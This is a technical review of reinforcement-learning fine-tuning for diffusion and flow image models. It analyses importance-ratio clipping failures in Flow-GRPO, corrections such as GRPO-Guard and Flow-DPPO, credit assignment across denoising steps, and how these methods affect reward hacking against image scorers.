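In Flow-GRPO, clipping often fails to limit how far one batch of rollouts moves the model. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the importance ratio left the clipping band. The ratio never rose above the upper edge, and it often fell below the lower edge, but only at the last recorded step. Clipping therefore had no effect over most of the trajectory, and at the last step it acted only at the lower edge.

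### Why the ratio drifts downwards

The old model drew each recorded image from a Gaussian. The image therefore equals the old centre, $\mu_{\text{old}}$, plus $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z$, where $h$ is the step size and $z$ is the fresh noise. After an update, the current model's Gaussian has the same width but a slightly different centre, $\mu_\theta$. Let $\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_\theta$. Subtracting the old log-probability of the recorded image from the new one gives

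$$\log\rho_t = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 h} + \frac{\|z\|^2}{2} = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 h} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{h}}$$

The last term depends on random sampling and averages zero. The term before it is negative whichever way the centre moves, because the recorded images are scattered around the old centre and any move takes the new centre further from them on average.

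This bias varies with the denoising step because the divisor contains the variance of the sampler's noise. Flow-GRPO adds less noise as the image gets cleaner, so the same change in the centre lowers the log ratio much more near the end of the trajectory. The random term also varies more there.

The average log ratio equals minus a KL divergence for any pair of distributions, so it is negative for a language model's tokens as well as for an image model's denoising steps. Wang, Liang and colleagues present this bias as a difference between the two kinds of model, but in practice they probably differ in the size of the bias. A single denoising step sets tens of thousands of numbers at once, and a small change in each adds up.

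The downward bias keeps the ratio away from the upper limit, which is the only limit that restrains updates towards high-scoring images. Training therefore keeps over-confident updates of this kind, and clipping does not limit them even when an image scored well only because the scorer overrated it. The bias also brings the ratio to the lower limit early, so training discards many of its updates away from low-scoring images.

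### Averages instead of sums

The true importance ratio for a single step, like the ratio for a whole trajectory, averages exactly 1 because a few very large values balance the many small ones. Wang, Liang and colleagues measured averages below 1, which seems to contradict this.

Let $m = \|\Delta\mu\|/(\sigma_t\sqrt{h})$, the distance the centre has moved in units of the sampler's noise. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the log ratio has mean $-m^2/2$ and variance $m^2$. At $m=1$, half of all ratios are below $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61.

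The measured averages differ from 1 because the software averages the log-probabilities of an image's entries, whereas the true log-probability of the whole image is their sum. Code that Bytedance (2026) adapted from Flow-GRPO's sampler does this, and Wang, Priye and colleagues describe the same practice in Flow-GRPO implementations generally. With $D$ entries, averaging divides both the mean and the standard deviation of the log ratio by $D$, which eliminates the very large ratios that would have brought the average back to 1.

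Suppose the image array has 65,536 entries (16 channels of 64 × 64), the centre has moved by $m=10$, and the clipping band extends 0.0001 either side of 1, as in Flow-GRPO.

| | Sum over entries (true ratio) | Average over entries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the log ratio | −50 | −0.00076 |
| Standard deviation of the log ratio | 10 | 0.00015 |
| Average of the ratio itself | 1 | 0.9992 |

With averaging, both clipping limits lie above the mean ratio, the lower by 4.3 standard deviations and the upper by 5.7, so the ratio is almost always below both. Clipping therefore stops nearly all low-scoring images from influencing the update at this step, but almost no high-scoring ones.

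A value of 10 for $m$ is realistic. Wang, Priye and colleagues checked their formulas on a very small version of Stable Diffusion 3, trained with eight denoising steps. At the last step, they measured an average log ratio of −0.0027, as the formula predicted. Their figures imply that the centre had moved by about 9 noise widths.

Averaging delays clipping until the lopsidedness has become severe, but it does not create the lopsidedness by itself, since the mean lies five standard deviations below zero in both columns. If the code used sums, the ratio would leave a band of 0.0001 almost as soon as the model changed, while the bias was still negligible and the two limits worked about equally often. With averages, the model has to move several noise widths before the ratio comes near either limit. For an array of this size and this band, the upper limit is always at least 3.6 standard deviations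 above the mean, however far the mean shifts, so at most about one ratio in 7,000 would exceed it.

This calculation treats the random draws as unrelated to the change in the model, although training used those draws to determine the change. The measurements show no clipping at the upper limit, which suggests that this simplification introduces little error.

### Uneven steps

Neither limit had any effect at the earlier steps, which the downward bias cannot explain. The sampler adds more noise at those steps, so $m$ is smaller and the averaged ratio stays close to 1. A single clipping range is therefore too wide for the noisy early steps and too narrow for the cleaner later ones. Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute the failure of clipping to both the uneven spread of the ratios and their low average.

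The sizes of the gradients are uneven too. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that the gradients in Flow-GRPO differed about 20-fold between denoising steps and grew as the noise level fell. Xu, Zhang and colleagues identified the same growing weight on nearly clean images there.

To see where the damage occurred, Wang, Liang and colleagues took noisy images from different points in the trajectory and had the hacked model predict the finished picture from each in a single step. At high noise levels, the model predicted a simple, uniform scene containing only the main subjects, such as a dog and a table. At low noise levels, it could no longer refine details and left visible noise in the finished picture. Both stages had deteriorated, although the largest gradients came from the low-noise steps. This is consistent with damage spreading between steps through the model's shared weights, but also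 with the researchers' own explanation that the upper clipping limit failed at every step.

### Ratio normalisation and gradient reweighting

One remedy would be a separate clipping band for every denoising step, but developers would have to tune each band again for every model and task. GRPO-Guard instead changes the ratio so that one band suits all steps. Its ratio normalisation adds the bias back to the log ratio and then multiplies the result by the width of the sampler's noise:

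$$\log\hat\rho_t = \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\left(\log\rho_t + \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 h}\right) = -\Delta\mu\cdot z$$

The addition centres the log ratio on zero. In the worked example, this alone would put about a quarter of the ratios above the upper limit and a quarter below the lower one. The multiplication removes the sampler's noise level from the spread, which makes ratios at different steps comparable. It also makes the log ratios much smaller, so GRPO-Guard uses a band of 0.000002 either side of 1, or 0.000004 when PickScore is the reward.

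Normalising the ratio also makes the gradient at each step proportional to the step size $h$. The sampler's steps differ in length, so the longest would have the most influence. GRPO-Guard corrects this by dividing the loss at each step by $h$. Together, normalisation and division reduced the variation in gradient size from about 20-fold to 2.5-fold. Clipping then occurred at all steps, about equally often at the upper and lower limits.

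Wang, Liang and colleagues tested the parts separately by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 480 steps on text rendering. In the table, $\beta$ is a factor that stays nearly constant across Flow-GRPO's steps.

| Version | Size of the gradient at each step | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | $\beta(\Delta\mu+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z)/\sigma_t^2$ | Held-out score falls sharply |
| Bias added back | $\beta\sqrt{h}\,z/\sigma_t$ | Much smaller fall |
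| Full ratio normalisation | $\beta h z$ | Smaller fall still, slightly slower gain in text accuracy |
| Normalisation and division by $h$ | $\beta z$ | Small fall, somewhat faster gain in text accuracy |

The second row is the best evidence that clipping itself matters. Adding back the bias removes $\Delta\mu$ from the gradient, but in the worked example this changes the gradient of an unclipped step by only about 4%, because $\Delta\mu$ is 10 noise widths long and the random draw $z$ is about 256. Most of the benefit presumably comes from the updates that clipping now stops.

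Wang, Liang and colleagues tried rebalancing the gradients without correcting the ratio, using the step weights from TempFlow-GRPO, another variant of Flow-GRPO. Text accuracy rose much faster, but reward hacking also began much earlier.

### Image quality at matched proxy scores

The main experiments compare GRPO-Guard with its baselines after the same number of training steps, when their proxy scores were nearly equal. None of the runs used a KL penalty. The held-out average combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the original model's score, so the original model gets 1.00.

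| Model and reward | Method | Proxy score | ImageReward | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, text | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 23.3 | 1.47 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | DanceGRPO | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
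| | GRPO-Guard | 0.81 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | DanceGRPO | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.02 |

On text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5, GRPO-Guard prevented almost all of the decline in the held-out average but lowered text accuracy by 0.01. It also preserved abilities that the text-rendering reward did not measure. The GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52 under Flow-GRPO but was 0.65 under GRPO-Guard. Under Flow-GRPO, lettering took up a growing share of each picture during training, until the model generated little else.

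The GenEval run on the same model went less well. GRPO-Guard raised the held-out average only from 0.84 to 0.89, and ImageReward stayed far below the original model's 1.06, so better clipping reduced the hacking but did not remove it. In runs by Liu and colleagues, Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached the same GenEval score of 0.95 without any loss of ImageReward. The two studies scored images for different prompts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that better clipping cannot replace the KL penalty on this task.

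Combining clipping with a KL penalty would make sense, because even perfect clipping limits only how far the model moves in one round of rollouts, not how far it can drift over a whole run. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* tests this combination on text rendering, with a penalty coefficient of 0.04. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably. With the same penalty, GRPO-Guard consistently outperformed Flow-GRPO and reached a higher held-out score.

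The PickScore runs again show that related metrics can miss reward hacking. Flow-GRPO's held-out average rose to 1.16, yet its images had distorted bodies and nearly the same face for every random seed. GRPO-Guard's images kept realistic proportions and varied faces, but the two methods' averages differed by only 0.04.

DanceGRPO failed in a way of its own. FLUX.1-dev began to produce pictures covered in horizontal and vertical stripes, which did not appear with GRPO-Guard at similar proxy scores. DanceGRPO keeps the sampler's noise at a constant level $\eta$, which might seem to avoid the imbalance between steps. But its sampler multiplies the effect of a change in velocity by

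$$1+\frac{\eta^2(1-t)}{2t}$$

and this factor grows as the image gets cleaner. GRPO-Guard uses a different step weight for DanceGRPO for this reason. No experiment isolates the cause of the stripes, so they could come from the failed clipping, the uneven gradients or both.

People also compared 100 pairs of images from the GenEval and text-rendering runs. They clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images to the baselines' for image quality and overall. Wang, Liang and colleagues do not report as clear a lead for how well the images matched the prompt, where the baselines' high proxy scores would help most.

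Some of GRPO-Guard's improvement may come from its lower learning rate, which can reduce drift by itself. It used 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Flow-GRPO used 0.0003) and 0.0002 on FLUX.1-dev. The matched proxy scores partly address this concern because they show that GRPO-Guard did not simply learn less, but a baseline with the same learning rate would have addressed it better.

Wang, Liang and colleagues say their method cannot eliminate hacking caused by faults in the reward model. They suggest trying larger reward models next, but note that scoring large groups of images with them would take a lot of compute. They also call the imbalance in clipping and gradients the root cause of the hacking in Flow-GRPO. However, it seems to be only one cause, since the model still deteriorated in their GenEval experiment after they reduced the imbalance.

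Other developers have nevertheless adopted the correction. *UniGRPO* (2026), which trains models that reason in text before making an image, uses ratio normalisation because ordinary clipping often fails in diffusion models. The documentation for verl-omni's *GRPO-Guard* (2026) describes a version for a general training library, with the same bias correction and division by step size.

### Is a corrected ratio a good measure of change?

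Ratio normalisation leaves $-\Delta\mu\cdot z$, which still contains the random draw $z$. In the worked example with a centred ratio, half the steps stay inside the band and half fall outside it, although the model has moved the same distance at every step. Larger changes push more ratios outside the band, but whether clipping applies at any particular step still depends on the random draw.

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, argue on these grounds that centring the ratio treats a symptom. They replace the clipping band with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and current models at each step:

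$$D_t = \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 h}$$

GRPO-Guard removes this same term from the log ratio. The term contains no random draw, and it takes almost no extra computation because training already needs both centres. Flow-DPPO blocks an update only if $D_t$ exceeds a threshold and the update would move the model further from the old one. It always allows updates that bring the model back. In a test without that exception, training collapsed because steps beyond the threshold could no longer recover.

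The table shows their results from training on several rewards at once. GenEval2 is a newer and harder version of GenEval. The PickScore column uses held-out prompts, and drift is the KL divergence from the pretrained model, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Method | GenEval2 | PickScore | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 22.07 | 3.81 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 22.32 | 3.33 |
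| | Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 22.58 | 2.49 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | Flow-GRPO | 46.8 | 22.62 | 0.79 |
| | GRPO-Guard | 49.0 | 21.99 | 1.01 |
| | Flow-DPPO | 57.7 | 22.90 | 0.49 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, GRPO-Guard improves on Flow-GRPO in every column and almost matches Flow-DPPO on GenEval2. On FLUX.2-klein, it drifts further than Flow-GRPO and has a lower PickScore, so it does not protect every model. Flow-DPPO has the highest scores and the least drift on both models. However, these scores measure quality, not variety, and on GenEval2 alone, Flow-DPPO's scores on unrelated prompts still declined late in training, though less than the other methods'.

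Flow-DPPO's advantage was clearest when Ping and colleagues updated the model twice from each batch of rollouts. Flow-GRPO then stopped improving or got worse, while Flow-DPPO continued to improve. Reusing rollouts is a harder test of any limit on updates because, by the second update, the model already differs from the one that made the images.

Wang, Priye and colleagues keep the ratio but use its mean and variance, calculated from the formulas above, to rescale it so that its spread matches the clipping band. They also weaken the update at any denoising step where the model has moved beyond a set budget. In small runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with PickScore as the reward, ratio normalisation without a budget reached its best validation score, 0.833 on a rescaled PickScore, at training step 40. By step 80 the score had fallen to 0.813, and movement at the late denoising steps had risen to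 3.4 times the budget. This was training instability, since the proxy reward itself fell. The calibrated version kept improving and won on 61% of test prompts in a comparison of each model's best checkpoint.

On FLUX.1-dev, the same researchers found much less reason to correct the ratio. Plain Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of 0.8430, the calibrated method 0.8429 and ratio normalisation 0.8383, and the three were statistically indistinguishable on GenEval. Flow-GRPO's clipping rate in these runs was between 96% and 99%, whereas Wang, Liang and colleagues had found no clipping before the last step. Clipping can evidently fail by happening too often as well as too rarely. Even such frequent clipping made little difference to the final proxy score in these runs, though they used one random seed and did not measure hacking with held-out scorers.

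## What goes wrong when every denoising step gets the same final reward?

A trajectory-based method assigns a single score to a long chain of decisions. The early denoising steps determine the layout of a picture, such as how many objects it contains and where they are, while the late steps determine textures and other fine detail. Since every step gets the same advantage, a step can gain or lose credit for something that another step did. This is a problem of credit assignment, the task of tracing a result back to the decisions behind it.

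Suppose the prompt is "a cat to the left of a lamp". A correct layout, settled early, adds 0.8 to the score, and sharp fur, settled late, adds 0.2. Four images happen to cover every combination:

| Image | Layout | Fur | Score | Advantage for every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Sharp | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| B | Correct | Blurred | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| C | Wrong | Sharp | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| D | Wrong | Blurred | 0.0 | −1.21 |

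The late steps that blurred the fur in image B get +0.73, and the late steps that made it sharp in image C get −0.73. These errors cancel in the long run. Averaged over the group, sharp fur gets +0.24 and blurred fur gets −0.24, which fits the proof by Fan and colleagues that the shared score gives the correct gradient on average. But the layout adds random swings of 0.97 to that signal, so it takes many images to detect it.

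He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, measured how much each step affects the score. They made one step random and used a deterministic ODE sampler for the rest, so only the random step could make the scores differ. Across 200 prompts with 24 images each, PickScore varied most when the random step was one of the first three, and hardly at all when it was one of the last three.

Early steps may affect the score more only because Flow-GRPO's sampler adds much more noise during them. The spread of scores closely followed the amount of noise, so the same amount might affect the score about equally at any step. Either way, the late noise draws barely influence the score, yet they receive the same advantage as the early ones in training.

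### The scorer rates a rougher picture

The shared score is also computed on rougher images than users will see, because Flow-GRPO trains on images from a 10-step SDE sampler. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, traced the visible grain in these images to the sampler's arithmetic.

At each step, the network's velocity gives an estimate of the finished picture, $\hat x_0$, and of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$. Flow-GRPO's step blends the two and adds a fresh draw $z$:

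$$x_{t-h} = (1-(t-h))\,\hat x_0 + \left(t-h-\frac{\sigma_t^2 h}{2t}\right)\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z$$

After this step, the image should contain noise of size $t-h$, because that is what the network expects at the next noise level. The two noise terms are independent, so their squares add, and the actual size is

$$\sqrt{(t-h)^2 + \frac{\sigma_t^2h^2}{t} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t^2 h}{2t}\right)^2}$$

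The sampler therefore always leaves too much noise. The excess vanishes as the steps become infinitely small, but ten steps are far from that limit. The excess is worst at the last step, where the target noise level is zero and no later step can remove it.

Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ is the noise setting. Liu and colleagues varied both $a$ and the number of steps. The table below compares their results with the noise left by the last step, calculated from the formula assuming equal steps and given as a share of the starting noise.

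| Steps | $a$ | Noise left | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.7 | 2% | Baseline for speed |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% | Slow, because the images vary too little |
| 10 | 0.7 | 8% | Over four times as fast as 40 steps |
| 10 | 1.0 | 12% | No better than 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 17% | No consistent gain in speed, sometimes slower |

Liu and colleagues tested the noise setting $a$ on text rendering. They tested the number of steps on all three of their tasks, without a KL penalty. Some leftover noise is evidently worth accepting for variety and speed, but when they raised $a$ further, training failed. The text reward cannot go below zero, so if the noise makes every image in a group unreadable, they all score the same and the model has nothing to learn from.

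Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *G²RPO*, give a reason to doubt that ranking rough images is good enough. They denoised the same noisy image using different numbers of steps. The resulting images had similar content but different details, and their HPS-v2.1 scores differed enough to change the advantages within a group and sometimes the direction of the update.

Wang and Yu's correction, called Flow-CPS, chooses the two noise terms so that they always add up to the right amount:

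$$x_{t-h} = (1-(t-h))\,\hat x_0 + (t-h)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\hat\epsilon + (t-h)\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)z$$

Here $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the noise is fresh. For a step from $t=0.5$ to $0.4$ with $\eta=0.7$, the old noise has size 0.18 and the fresh noise 0.36, and they combine to exactly 0.40. Flow-GRPO's sampler with $a=0.7$ leaves noise of size 0.415. At the last step, $t-h$ is zero, so Flow-CPS adds no noise.

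That creates a new difficulty, because the log-probability of a step includes the squared distance from the centre divided by the variance of the fresh noise. Wang and Yu drop the division and use only the squared distance. Flow-CPS failed to converge with the division in place. Dropping it from ordinary Flow-GRPO sped up early training but left the final result about the same, so some of Flow-CPS's early speed may come from this change rather than from cleaner images.

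The final scores were still higher on most tasks. With PickScore as the reward, FLUX.1-dev reached 24.25, compared with 23.90, although Wang and Yu trained it with 6 steps and tested it with 28. FLUX.1-schnell, which needs only 4 steps, reached 23.78, compared with 23.39. Text accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was 0.975, compared with 0.966. On GenEval, both samplers reached 0.97 with a KL penalty.

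Cleaner images did not prevent reward hacking. Without the KL penalty, the GenEval runs degraded badly or collapsed with both samplers. Wang and Yu acknowledge that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better picture, because the trained images often contained too much detail. Training on PickScore tended to add texture, while training on HPSv2 seemed to improve fine detail and the rendering of light and shadow. A scorer rates clean images more consistently, but it still gives higher scores to busy textures, and training can then exploit that bias more efficiently.

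### Randomness at one step

TempFlow-GRPO attributes scores to individual steps by branching. The sampler runs deterministically from the starting noise to a chosen step, takes that step in several random ways, and finishes each branch deterministically. If the branches score differently, the difference must come from the random step. The existing scorer is enough because it still rates finished pictures.

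He et al. branch at every step in turn. They keep Flow-GRPO's group size of 24 by using four starting noises with six branches each. They compare each branch only with others from the same starting noise. More starting noises helped early in training, and more branches per noise helped later.

In the cat example, branching late from a correct layout would give scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and advantages of +1 and −1. The layout no longer affects the comparison. But because the trainer divides by the standard deviation of each small group, the signal for sharp fur is about four times as strong as before and equals the signal for a correct layout. If the scorer gives higher scores to sharp fur only because of a quirk, branching alone increases that quirk's effect on training.

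Flow-GRPO gives steps with nearly clean images the most influence, although the noise drawn at those steps hardly affects the score. The method's second change corrects this by weighting each step's loss in proportion to the noise the sampler adds there, $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}$, so that steps of equal length have equal influence.

Branching requires more sampling. By a simple count, finishing a branch from each of ten steps takes 45 network evaluations, while Flow-GRPO needs 10 for an image. The branching method was still well ahead when He and colleagues plotted PickScore against GPU-hours. On GenEval, it reached 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO. It reached 0.95 after about 2,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took 5,600. On FLUX.1-dev with HPSv3 as the reward, it took 80 training steps to match Flow-GRPO's result after 300.

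Better credit assignment explains only part of the improvement. He and colleagues report that after 1,200 training steps on GenEval, noise weighting raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92, branching added about 5 points, and comparing images that share a starting noise added 2 points. The largest gain came from changing how much each denoising step counts, which a developer could do while still giving every step the same reward.

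MixGRPO (2025) limits the randomness less strictly, using random steps within a window that moves along the trajectory as training proceeds and deterministic steps elsewhere. It trains only on the steps in the window, which saves compute. Zhou and colleagues describe its benefit as faster training with comparable results. The random steps in the window still share one score, so the credit problem is reduced but not eliminated.

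Zhou and colleagues' own method, Granular-GRPO, uses only one random step, as TempFlow-GRPO does. All the images in a group start from the same noisy picture, so the trainer has to compute the network's prediction for that picture only once. To address the step-count problem, the method finishes each branch several times, for example with eight remaining steps and again with four. It calculates a separate advantage for each version and adds them up. A branch that scores well at only one step count therefore gets a smaller total advantage than one that scores well at all of them.

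*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes two other methods, which group or weight the steps without branching. Chunk-GRPO treats neighbouring steps as a block because their decisions are so closely related that separate credit would mostly be noise. PCPO weights each step in proportion to its contribution to the final reward.

### Step-level rewards and skipped steps

The idea that a shared reward causes hacking, and not just slow learning, dates from before Flow-GRPO. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, argued that a single final reward ignores the sequence in which an image takes shape, and that this mismatch encourages the model to overfit the scorer. Their method, TDPO, trains a small extra network called a critic to predict the final score from each noisy image. The reward for a step is the difference

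$$r(x_0,c) - V_\phi(x_t,c)$$

where $V_\phi$ is the prediction. If the critic expects 0.7 from a noisy image and the finished picture scores 0.9, the step from that image gets +0.2. The critic has only five layers and takes its input from the scorer's own image encoder, which keeps it cheap.

Subtracting the critic's prediction at $x_t$ from the final reward removes the effect of earlier steps, because the prediction can already reflect whether the layout in $x_t$ is good or bad. The effect of later steps remains, because $r(x_0,c)$ also depends on them. A full correction would compare the critic's predictions just before and just after the step.

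TDPO also updates the weights after every denoising step instead of once per batch. Zhang and colleagues found that the critic's active neurons tended to overfit early training experience, while inactive ones seemed to protect against over-optimisation, so an extended version, TDPO-R, regularly resets the most active neurons. To measure hacking, they trained on one scorer and tested on others. They reported a better balance between learning speed and held-out scores than earlier methods achieved.

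A later comparison was much less favourable. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with four methods until each reached an aesthetic score of 7, then measured ImageReward and variety. They also ran each method with their own addition, AdaScope, which trains on only part of the trajectory. The variety column uses LPIPS, which measures visual difference between images, and higher values mean more variety. D3PO learns from preferences between images.

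| Method | Hours to reach 7 | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 | 0.97 | 0.581 |
| DDPO + AdaScope | 5.2 | 1.03 | 0.672 |
| DPOK | 14.8 | 0.79 | 0.623 |
| DPOK + AdaScope | 7.0 | 0.81 | 0.674 |
| D3PO | 19.7 | 0.89 | 0.620 |
| D3PO + AdaScope | 13.5 | 0.76 | 0.665 |
| TDPO | 9.5 | −0.47 | 0.412 |
| TDPO + AdaScope | 4.4 | 0.07 | 0.604 |

TDPO learned faster than the other three unmodified methods, but at the same aesthetic score it had by far the worst ImageReward and the least variety. DDPO, which gives every step the same reward, did much better on both. The comparison comes from a paper promoting a rival method, and it lists TDPO, not TDPO-R, so it may leave out the neuron resets. Even so, the gap in ImageReward is too large to dismiss.

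AdaScope chooses which denoising steps to train on separately for each prompt. At every step, it uses the model's current estimate of the finished picture to track the reward and the CLIP score, which measures how well the picture fits the prompt. Training starts once the changes in the CLIP score settle down, which suggests that the picture has a stable structure. It stops once the reward no longer improves noticeably from step to step. On average, the chosen interval ran from about step 5 to step 32.

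At equal aesthetic scores, AdaScope increased variety for all four methods and roughly halved the training time for three of them. ImageReward rose for three methods and fell for D3PO. The comparison is useful because the runs had the same proxy reward. An ablation showed that adapting the interval to each prompt raised the reward faster than using a fixed interval, but it did not show whether skipping the early steps or the late ones protected variety.

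AdaScope and TempFlow-GRPO disagree less about the early steps than they seem to. In AdaScope, Yan and colleagues skip these steps because their effect on the reward is too noisy to learn from, while in TempFlow-GRPO, He and colleagues emphasise them because they affect the reward most. But if the trajectory has 50 steps, as in the original DDPO experiments, the first five correspond to only one of the ten steps in Flow-GRPO. Branching also removes much of the noise that makes the early steps hard to learn from. Both methods reduce the influence of the last steps.

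### Does sharing the reward cause hacking?

Several of the same researchers make a stronger claim in a later paper, *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They argue that reward hacking stems from giving every step the same reward, because a model can then find shortcuts that earn the reward repeatedly.

The mathematics does not support the shared reward as a general explanation for reward hacking. The policy gradient multiplies each step's gradient by the final score because every step helped determine the image, not because the model earns the score again at each step. Replacing the final score with each step's exact advantage would reduce the gradient's variance without changing its average, so the model would still move towards images that the scorer overrates, and probably sooner.

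A shared reward could still make hacking worse at a given score. Noisy updates push the weights in directions unrelated to the reward, and some of those changes may damage the images. Consistent with this, He and colleagues' model reached higher scores than Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv3 while keeping a lower KL divergence from the original model. But less drift doesn't guarantee better images, and their main experiments measured success only by the reward used in training. They also kept a KL penalty throughout, though with coefficients a tenth the size of those Liu and colleagues report.

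Few papers on step-level methods have tested directly for hacking. Wang, Liang and colleagues observed in 2025 that most of this work, including TempFlow-GRPO, Granular-GRPO, MixGRPO and Flow-CPS, aimed at efficiency and overlooked over-optimisation. Granular-GRPO is a partial exception, because Zhou and colleagues also tested it on scorers not used in training, where it scored higher than the baselines. They trained without a KL penalty, which makes the result more informative, but scores from related scorers can rise together even when the images get worse.

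*Explore or Converge?* does measure hacking. Its method, SGPO, divides the trajectory into three stages and gives each a different reward:

- In the early stage, the model earns more the further the noisy image moves from its starting noise.
- In the middle stage, it earns the usual final score, plus a bonus for changing the predicted picture in ways that improve its fit to the prompt.
- In the late stage, it loses reward if the predicted picture differs from what the original model makes for the same prompt.

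The researchers trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with each of seven methods until its aesthetic score was about 6, then compared the results on 12 other metrics. SGPO was first or second on all 12. TDPO was last on eight, including ImageReward, prompt alignment and all three measures of variety, although its aesthetic score was only slightly higher than the others'. Of two other methods designed for sparse rewards, DenseReward had the second-lowest variety by LPIPS, while B2DiffusionRL was among the best on five metrics. Giving the steps more specific rewards is evidently not enough to prevent hacking.

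SGPO's success is also hard to attribute to using separate rewards for each stage, because the late-stage reward keeps the model close to the original. In an ablation with PickScore as the reward, the middle stage alone left the CLIP score at 0.239, the same as the baseline. Adding the late-stage reward raised it to 0.244, and adding the early-stage reward made no further difference. Images therefore seem to fit the prompt better because the model stays close to the original. SGPO also lost some quality late in training, when the aesthetic score was high.

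Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty in *PAST*. They add a reward for moving away from the starting noise, stop training on a trajectory once the picture looks clean and fits the prompt, and apply a KL penalty that grows as the noise disappears. They expect stopping early to reduce hacking because it leaves out steps that no longer improve the picture. Because the method combines all three changes, better images would not show that the shared reward had been the problem.

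AdaScope is a cleaner test because it changes only which steps are trained. The steps inside its interval still share one final score, yet its models kept more variety at equal reward. Some of the skipped steps may have received especially misleading credit, which would support the case against a shared reward. Skipping steps may instead have given the model fewer ways to adjust fine details to raise the score. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

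The evidence on TempFlow-GRPO's noise weighting is less encouraging. In the text-rendering test by Wang, Liang and colleagues, the weights sped up both learning and reward hacking when used without a corrected importance ratio. They may have sped up training without changing the trade-off between text accuracy and image quality, in which case the model's images would be no worse than Flow-GRPO's at equal text accuracy. They may also have made that trade-off worse. The weights favour the noisy early steps, where clipping rarely takes effect in Flow-GRPO, so clipping would do little to limit larger updates there. GRPO-Guard, which combines similarly balanced steps with working clipping, kept held-out scores almost intact on the same task, so balancing the steps is not harmful in itself.

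## Is it safer to backpropagate the reward through the denoising steps?

Policy-gradient methods learn from a single number for each finished image, its score. Most learned scorers are neural networks, so we can also calculate how changing any pixel would change the score. Direct-gradient methods backpropagate this information through the sampler and adjust the model's weights so that the same starting noise produces a higher-scoring image. They need no step probabilities or importance ratios, and they work with an ordinary ODE sampler. They avoid the noisy updates and faulty clipping of trajectory-based methods, but they don't fix flaws in the scorer.

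The scorer must be differentiable, meaning its score changes smoothly with the image. PickScore and HPS qualify, but GenEval's object count doesn't, because it changes only in whole numbers. Developers can sometimes find a differentiable substitute. Clark and colleagues used an object detector's confidence instead of a count, and wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression.

### Why long chains cause trouble

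With $N$ steps of size $h$, numbered down to 1 for the last, the effect of the weights on the finished image is

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\prod_{j<i}\left(I-h\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x_j}\right)\right]h\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

The product in brackets describes how the later steps pass on a change made at step $i$. If each factor enlarges a change by 10%, the change grows 1.6-fold over 5 steps, 2.6-fold over 10 and 117-fold over 50. If each factor shrinks it by 10%, only half a percent is left after 50 steps. The early steps can therefore dominate the update or contribute almost nothing to it.

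Backpropagation also requires storing the network's internal results from every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimated that this would take about 1 terabyte of memory for 50 steps of Stable Diffusion. Training small added matrices (LoRA) instead of the full weights halved the requirement, and storing only some of the results and recalculating the rest reduced it to 15 gigabytes. This made backpropagation through all the steps practical, but in their first attempt the model collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. Their method, AlignProp, instead sends the gradient back through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50.

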